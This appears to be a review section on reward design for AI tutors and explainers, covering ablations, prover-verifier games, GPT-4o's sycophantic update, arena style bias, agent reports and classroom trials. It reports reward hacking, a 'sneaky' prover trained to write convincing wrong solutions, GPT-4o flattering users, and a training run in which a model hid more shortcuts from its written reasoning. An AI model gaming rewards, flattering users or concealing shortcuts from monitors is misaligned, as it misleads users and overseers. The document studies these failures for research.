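Macina and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter tutor several times, leaving out one component each time to find out what each contributed. The last column of the table comes from MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues with human teachers. A separate scoring model compared the tutor's next reply with the one the teacher had written.

| Training | Gain on new problems | Dialogues that gave away the solution | Scored above the human teacher |
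|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the simulated gain was practically the same as with them. The student did about equally well whether it had worked out the method or copied it, so rewarding the gain didn't discourage the tutor from giving away the solution. The new problem and the hidden text remove most of the advantage of giving away the answer, but they don't penalize it.

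In the last row's run, the tutor often used up its space on private reasoning, so 27% of its turns reached the student empty and couldn't contain the solution. The 13% in that row therefore doesn't mean that hiding the tutor's words encourages telling. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be repeatable.

The simulated gain is also a poor way to compare tutors. TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues under this test and still produced a gain of 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a gain of 0.21, and the largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, produced 0.29. The student's own attempts stay in view during the test and seem to help it whatever the tutor does.

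The gates reduce telling but don't eliminate it. The three smaller EDUARDO tutors still gave away the solution in 25% to 32% of dialogues. The largest did so in 9%, the same as before training. A different model judged the final dialogues, so some of these may be cases the training judge had let through.

During development, the researchers also saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, or fill turns with empty remarks while the student improved unaided. The judge's instructions now require it to reject dialogues in which the tutor dictates the answer or never engages with the problem. A policy could still learn a subtler version of either trick, such as asking questions so leading that each has only one possible reply.

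### Benchmark results and a lost habit

On MathDial, the scoring model rated the largest EDUARDO tutor's reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the same model before training and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Eedi, another collection of real tutoring dialogues, training lowered the rate from 84% to 82%. On MathTutorBench, a general test of tutoring skills, the tutor scored 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80.

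TutorMoments, a fourth benchmark, continues real tutoring situations with a simulated student, played here by a model that had no part in the training. A judge scores how well the tutor supports the student (scaffolding), how far it pushes for exact reasoning (rigour) and whether it avoids helping too much. The researchers ran the benchmark with a plain prompt and with one that explained what the judge would look for.

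| Tutor | Prompt | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoiding over-help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Same model before training | Explains the scoring | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | Explains the scoring | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
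| Claude Opus 4.8 | Explains the scoring | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Training clearly improved the tutor, but telling the untrained model what good tutoring looks like did more to improve rigour and reduce over-helping. The trained tutor takes much less compute to run, using about 155 tokens of private reasoning per turn under the plain prompt instead of about 970.

The most informative result is how the tutors' behaviour changed. Apart from the ban on telling, the reward includes no rule about teaching technique, so any other change shows what the test itself encourages. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Both get the student to write down reasoning that will still be visible during the test.

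The share of the tutor's moves that asked the student to work independently fell to 0%. Good tutors make this move as a student improves, so that the student learns to manage without them. The benefit comes mostly on later problems, but each training dialogue covered only one problem, so the reward didn't measure it. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of moves because the reward didn't account for the student's feelings. A near-transfer test measures teaching much better than a retest on the same problem, but training on it still eliminated requests for independent work, whose value the test couldn't detect.

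All of these scores come from models. Macina and colleagues evaluated EDUARDO on recorded and simulated dialogues, not with human learners, and they treat transfer to people as a separate question. Their simulated student can reread everything it wrote, while a child may forget something they got right ten minutes earlier.

### Teachers that explain a known solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) wanted explanations that would make good training material for other models. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, receives a problem with its correct solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Because the teacher doesn't have to solve the problem, it can be a small model.

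The reward is

R = U − 3K

U measures how well a student model can predict the correct solution after reading the explanation. It is the average log probability that the student gives to each token of that solution. If an explanation raises the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.9, U rises by log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59.

The teacher could achieve this by copying the solution into the explanation, since language models readily repeat text they have just been given. K is meant to prevent this by measuring how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's at each token of the explanation. The teacher is given the solution, while the student is given only the question and the explanation so far. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier for the distance between two policies, and K is its average over the whole explanation.

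In the earlier problem about m² − 2m + 1, if the explanation jumps straight to the answer, the teacher might give "8" a probability of 0.9 and the student only 0.01. With all other tokens grouped as one alternative, the divergence at that point is 3.8. If the explanation has already established that m² − 2m is 7 and that 1 remains to be added, the student might give "8" a probability of 0.6, and the divergence is 0.23. In an explanation of 20 tokens, the penalty for the unexplained jump is 3 × 3.8/20, or 0.57, which cancels nearly all of the 0.59 gained above.

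With an average alone, the teacher could still offset one large leap with many easy tokens. The full reward therefore adds two small terms, one for the least probable token in the solution and one for the largest leap in the explanation.

To test the result, the researchers trained new student models on explanations of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. They then gave the students different problems, without explanations, from two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test.

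| Training material for the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times as large | 46.6% |
| Teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5% |
| Teacher trained without the two extra terms | 47.4% |
| Teacher trained without K | 34.1% |

Without K, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students did worse than a student with no extra training. This is a clear case of reward hacking. The advantage over DeepSeek-R1's material is less certain, because more than a third of it comes from one extra correct answer on one test, a competition with only 30 problems.

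Cetin and colleagues also found good evidence that the reward tracks usefulness in ordinary texts. Before training a teacher with reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations of every problem. They ranked the 16 by reward and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and student performance was 0.89.

None of this shows that people find the explanations clearer. Sakana AI's announcement compares them to the concise, clear work of expert human educators, but this is based on its researchers' reading of examples, not on a test with readers. The explanations were 39% longer on average than the edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. One published example, about how many sheets of paper a double-sided document needs, is interrupted by "wait" and repeatedly checks the same formula. A model learning to reason may benefit from seeing those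 checks, but most people would rather hear that each sheet holds two pages and that a leftover page needs its own sheet.

The penalty K has a similar limitation. It favours steps to which the student model assigns high probability, so it would discourage an unusual analogy that the model rates as unlikely, even if the analogy makes the topic clear to a beginner.

### Provers and a verifier that learns from deception

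A second model can also be used to check answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained only to get school mathematics problems right. The model's solutions became longer, began to solve each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

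The researchers wanted solutions that were easy to check, so they set up a game between a prover and a much smaller verifier. The prover sometimes has instructions to be helpful and sometimes to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong solution that looks right. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In each round, the researchers first train a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers, and then train the prover against it. If v is the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average of its batch, the prover's reward is

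R = v if v is positive and the solution suits the role

R = −v if v is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role

R = −1 if v is zero or negative

Training rewards the helpful prover most for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. It rewards the sneaky prover for wrong solutions, which give the verifier increasingly difficult mistakes to learn from.

One sneaky solution from a late round was for a problem about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet of wall with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and concluded that each flatmate would pay $100 instead of $75. Every other step was sound. Solutions from early rounds contained much more obvious nonsense.

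In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They became less accurate and slower as training progressed for the prover trained only for correctness. With the game, their accuracy and speed improved over successive rounds. People made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only model's solutions as on more legible ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*.

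OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) concludes that the training made text easier for people to evaluate. This is true compared with the early rounds of the game and with training for correctness alone. The final solutions were only about as easy to check as the original model's, but far more of them were correct, so the game was still valuable for preserving legibility while the prover improved.

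The evidence on deception is weaker. Contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that mistakes that fool a small model also tend to fool people. However, this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

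The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. The game worked similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to read. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, a developer can't assume that any weaker model will work as a checker.

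The game also depends on known answers. When the researchers rewarded the prover for any solution that convinced the verifier, correct or not, people's accuracy did not improve significantly, although this result also comes from the pilot study. For many explanations, such as an account of what a diagnosis means for a patient, nobody has correct final answers to train the verifier on.

### Separating solving from explaining

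Training with the game reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This loss is called the "legibility tax." Kirchner and colleagues suspected that it arose because the same text had to serve both to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and training another to make the result readable.

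Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work, and its reward depends on keeping the solver's answer and convincing a small verifier. A sneaky version of the translator sees the true answer and argues for a different one.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
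| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, because a translator that copies the solver's answer can't be much less accurate than the solver. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be too favourable, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

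The translations became shorter and better structured during training, but without human experiments it remains uncertain whether people find them easier to check. The solver failed on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still had to write up those wrong answers. A good write-up of a wrong answer should make the error easy to find, but the reward works slightly against this. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if its translation convinces the verifier less than average, and at most about 1.7 if it convinces the verifier more than average. The translator therefore does best with a wrong solution that looks a little more convincing than its other attempts.

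### What each reward can miss

In each of these projects, the policy could raise some version of the reward without explaining anything better, and the researchers had to add a safeguard.

| Method | What the second model does | Shortcut for the policy | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorRL | Tries the same problem again | State the answer | Penalty when a judge objects |
| EDUARDO | Solves a new problem from its own words | Have the student repeat a finished solution | Two pass-or-fail gates |
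| Reinforcement-Learned Teachers | Predicts the known solution | Copy the solution into the explanation | Penalty for unexplained leaps |
| Prover-verifier games | Judges whether a solution is correct | Make mistakes the verifier overlooks | Retrain the verifier on such mistakes |

The safeguards differ in how well they adapt. The penalty for leaps is computed from a formula and needs no judge, but it is fixed in advance. EDUARDO's gates rely on a model judge, so they are prone to the mistakes that such judges make with rubrics. The verifier in the prover-verifier game is the only safeguard that improves in response to new tricks, which is possible only because the correct answers are known.

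None of the safeguards makes the second model more like a person. Among these methods, only the prover-verifier game included a test of the trained model's explanations on people. The result is encouraging because it shows that a benefit to a small model can carry over to human readers, at least for school mathematics under time pressure. But the test measured how well people checked solutions, so it provides little evidence about whether a tutor or teacher trained on a model's success would help people learn.

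### Why checking and teaching are different goals

One of EDUARDO's practice problems asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. A prover could answer that 85,085 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and that these factors add up to 53. Anyone with a calculator can check this within seconds, but it doesn't show how to find the factors. Someone who has read it is hardly better prepared for the matching test problem, which asks the same about 34,034. An explanation that taught the method would show how to try small primes in turn and divide each time one fits. It would take longer to read and have more steps where an error could go unnoticed.

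The rewards reflect this difference. EDUARDO's gate would reject the prover's text because it gives the complete solution. If the prover withheld its answer, the verifier would have nothing to judge. A good tutoring dialogue may also be a poor proof, because it may include the student's false starts and leave out the tutor's own reasoning.

A verifier also has to reject convincing arguments for wrong answers, so the game keeps presenting it with such arguments. The Sakana AI teacher always starts from a correct solution, so its student never has to decide whether to believe the explanation. A student model that accepted everything it read would work well in that training, but readers of the finished model's explanations will sometimes encounter wrong ones.

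A developer therefore has to decide what readers need before choosing a second model's task. Readers deciding whether to rely on a single answer, such as a calculated drug dose, mostly need to be able to check it. Readers who will face the next problem alone need to learn the method, and a near-transfer test comes closer to measuring whether they have learned it.

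## Evidence from production systems and classrooms

Chatbot companies don't need to simulate readers because they have real ones. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and some of them clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading an answer. These clicks are cheap and arrive quickly, which avoids the two main problems with using human readers in training. However, they only record whether people liked an answer, which doesn't show whether they understood it.

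### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

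OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply to someone's business plan scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, although neither signal has become less accurate.

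OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. A small trial with real users went well, but it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial wasn't an independent check because the new users' feedback was largely the same proxy that training had just optimized. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

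The episode doesn't show how much of the harm came from the thumbs data. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison run without the thumbs data. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings may therefore be better for catching failures than for choosing between two decent explanations.

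### Public votes between two answers

The largest public record of what people prefer comes from websites that ask visitors to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, a tie, or neither. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors can't judge a model by its reputation because they learn the names only after voting.

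The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β. Leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In 2024, the organisation that ran the site, LMSYS, tried to separate style from substance by adding a term for each style feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here z is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measures the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 words against 40 counts much more than 500 against 520. The coefficient for length was 0.249, eight times that for lists (0.031), and those for headers and bold text were lower still. If z is scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than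 an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of the time.

Style also strongly affected votes in later arenas. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes people cast during their own conversations, and *RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models using fewer votes.

| Arena | Preference for longer answers | Example of a change after correcting for style |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (LMSYS) | Length had by far the largest style coefficient | Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th |
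| SEAL Showdown (Scale AI) | An answer won 67% of votes when 2,000 tokens longer and 20% when 2,000 tokens shorter | Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th |
| *RSI Arena* | The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes | The spread of ratings fell from 365 to 208 points |

On the usual rating scale, a 365-point lead means winning 89% of votes and a 208-point lead means winning 77%, so style accounted for much of the apparent difference between models in *RSI Arena*.

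Some preferences have nothing to do with the text. In SEAL Showdown, people favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought. People also favour some tones over others. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, so a calm, factual explanation starts at a disadvantage.

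These corrections have a serious weakness, which LMSYS acknowledges. Answer length was not randomized, and a longer answer may be better, for instance because it works through the steps of a problem. Correcting for length then underrates that answer.

If a correction removes bias, it should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 before the correction and 0.72 after it. The correlation between ratings and typical answer length also changed little, from 0.78 to 0.72. These results show no sign of improvement, although ten models are too few to be conclusive. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to about 137,000 French votes on 116 models and adds readability, vocabulary and sentence structure to the usual features. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features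 most consistently correlated with winning.

Developers have already optimised for these votes to some extent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the highest rating about two standard errors above the true value. The paper also estimates that limited extra arena data can improve results on a test drawn from the arena by up to 112%, and concludes that developers were overfitting to the arena rather than improving their models in general.

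A policy trained on corrected votes would probably do something similar with whatever the correction left out. Arena's first correction covered length and formatting, and it added emoji and tone only after newer models had become more emotionally expressive. A correction also can't recover information that the votes never contained. Voters don't answer questions about what they have read, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, warns that some may not read both answers carefully.

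### Reports written for someone who was already there

Coding agents work on software for minutes or hours, then report to a person who needs to check work they didn't watch. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, from July 2026, collects complaints from its author's own sessions. The agents invented labels such as "3-submission backtest budget" without defining them, used several names for the same document, and wrote as though the reader had followed every step. One commenter had asked a model to fix a calculation in a shared document. The model corrected it but added that the result was 10, not 5, which could only confuse later readers because they would never see the 5.

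Anthropic, the developer of one of these models, describes the same fault. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after long tasks the model can write in dense shorthand joined by arrows and refer to thinking the user never saw. It suggests telling the model that its final summary is for someone who saw none of the work, and that it should drop any vocabulary it developed during the task. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial for a later version, relays Anthropic's advice about another habit, replacing plain statements with metaphors, such as "a dial worth turning" for a parameter worth varying.

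If an instruction can fix these faults, the models can write more clearly than they do by default, and the faults are more likely to come from training than from a lack of ability. Although Anthropic reports that a different instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports in its own tests, it gives no measurements for its readability instruction.

The forum post suggests that the problem arises because the judge sees the whole session, while the user sees only the final message. For example, an agent repairing a billing program might privately name one of its tests "check B". It could finish by writing "Check B passes" or "The test for refunds in foreign currencies now passes." The session shows that these mean the same thing, so a judge that has read it has no reason to score the second higher, and will score the first higher if it favors brevity. Over many updates, the policy would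 learn to write for a reader who has seen the whole session.

This hypothesis is untested, and the author offers it as an outsider's guess. It fits the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges often credit claims an answer only implies. But the post also lists other possible causes. For example, agents may have learned to write mainly for other agents, and they can't tell how closely a user has been following. Companies disclose little about their training rewards, so outsiders can't check what the judges see.

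An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a policy on the same tasks, one with a judge that reads the whole session and the other with a judge that reads only what the user will see. They would then ask people who had not watched the work what the agent had changed and what remained to be done. A commenter on the post suggests giving the judge a random fragment, which would push the policy to write passages that make sense on their own. A judge without access to the work can't check whether the report is true, but a second judge with full access could do that separately.

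Readers may also struggle for reasons other than missing context. *Even more on AI and math* describes a proof by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that settled a theoretical computer science problem the post's author had first posed publicly in 2015. The proof ran to more than seven pages. The author found it superficially well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced more notation than even a specialist could keep in mind. The author found it easier to write a new proof, which took two pages and established a slightly stronger result.

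ChatGPT found no faults in its own proof and eventually accepted the author's too. A reward for correctness would therefore be about the same for both, although the author found their own proof much easier to follow. This is a single case, and the author admits that people usually find their own proofs easier to remember. A fair comparison would ask other specialists to read both proofs and explain the main idea or adapt it to a related problem.

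### A penalty that made a model less candid

An explanation can also be clear because it omits something awkward. Another commenter on the forum post objects that a rubric for clear writing can't distinguish a truth readers dislike from a falsehood they like if both are well written. An accident at Google shows how a reward can change what a text reveals.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, the working it writes before giving an answer. During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became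 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model took silently rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded the model was behaving much better.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, as Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of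 thought, another name for written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on such reasoning.

These results concern candour (whether a text discloses what the reader needs to know), not clarity. They matter for explanations because leaving out a problem is often easier than solving it. Suppose a judge gives lower marks for clarity when a medical answer says that two trials disagree about a dose. Since the policy can't resolve the disagreement, it can learn to leave it out. The answer is then easier to read but less useful to a patient deciding whether to rely on it.

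A comprehension test can miss what an explanation leaves out if its questions come from the explanation itself. It is better to base the questions on an independent record of what the reader should know. For a coding agent, the log of its actions could be used to write questions such as "Did the agent skip any tests?" Readers of a report that hides a skipped test would then score lower, even if the report is well written.

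### What classroom trials can measure

Schools and universities can measure outcomes that clicks and votes don't capture, such as whether students later solve problems without help. Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran a randomised crossover trial with 194 physics students at Harvard (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Each student studied one topic in an active-learning class and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4. Students learned more with the AI tutor, by an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and typically in less time.

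That is a very large effect, but it can't be credited to well-worded explanations alone. Students using the tutor also worked at their own pace and got immediate feedback, and the researchers had given the tutor worked solutions. The test came soon after each lesson, so it doesn't show how much students retained.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of what the AI wrote. The researchers randomly assigned high school classes in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed for tutoring, or with no AI. The tutoring version had teachers' advice on each problem and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

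| | Practice with AI, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No significant difference |

A reward based on practice results would have favoured both chatbots, and only the exam showed that the ordinary one did harm. TutorRL showed the same weakness with simulated students, who did best when the tutor gave them the answer. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so their approval wouldn't have exposed the problem either. However, the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as style, because only the tutoring version had the correct solutions.

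*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, held more of the setting constant. In this trial, 165 pupils at five British secondary schools chatted by text with either a human tutor or the LearnLM model, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. After help from LearnLM, pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone.

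This outcome resembles a near-transfer test and is available as soon as the pupil starts the next topic. But detecting a difference of 5.5 percentage points takes about 1,200 independent answers per group, by the formula used earlier for comprehension tests. The trial also compared whole conversations, which differ in the tutor's questions and response speed as well as in wording.

A tutoring platform could isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning pupils to one of two explanations with the same content, accuracy and timing, then comparing their results on the next topic. Developers could use these results as a noisy reward, but weekly results are too slow for most training runs and better suited to choosing between a few finished versions of a tutor.
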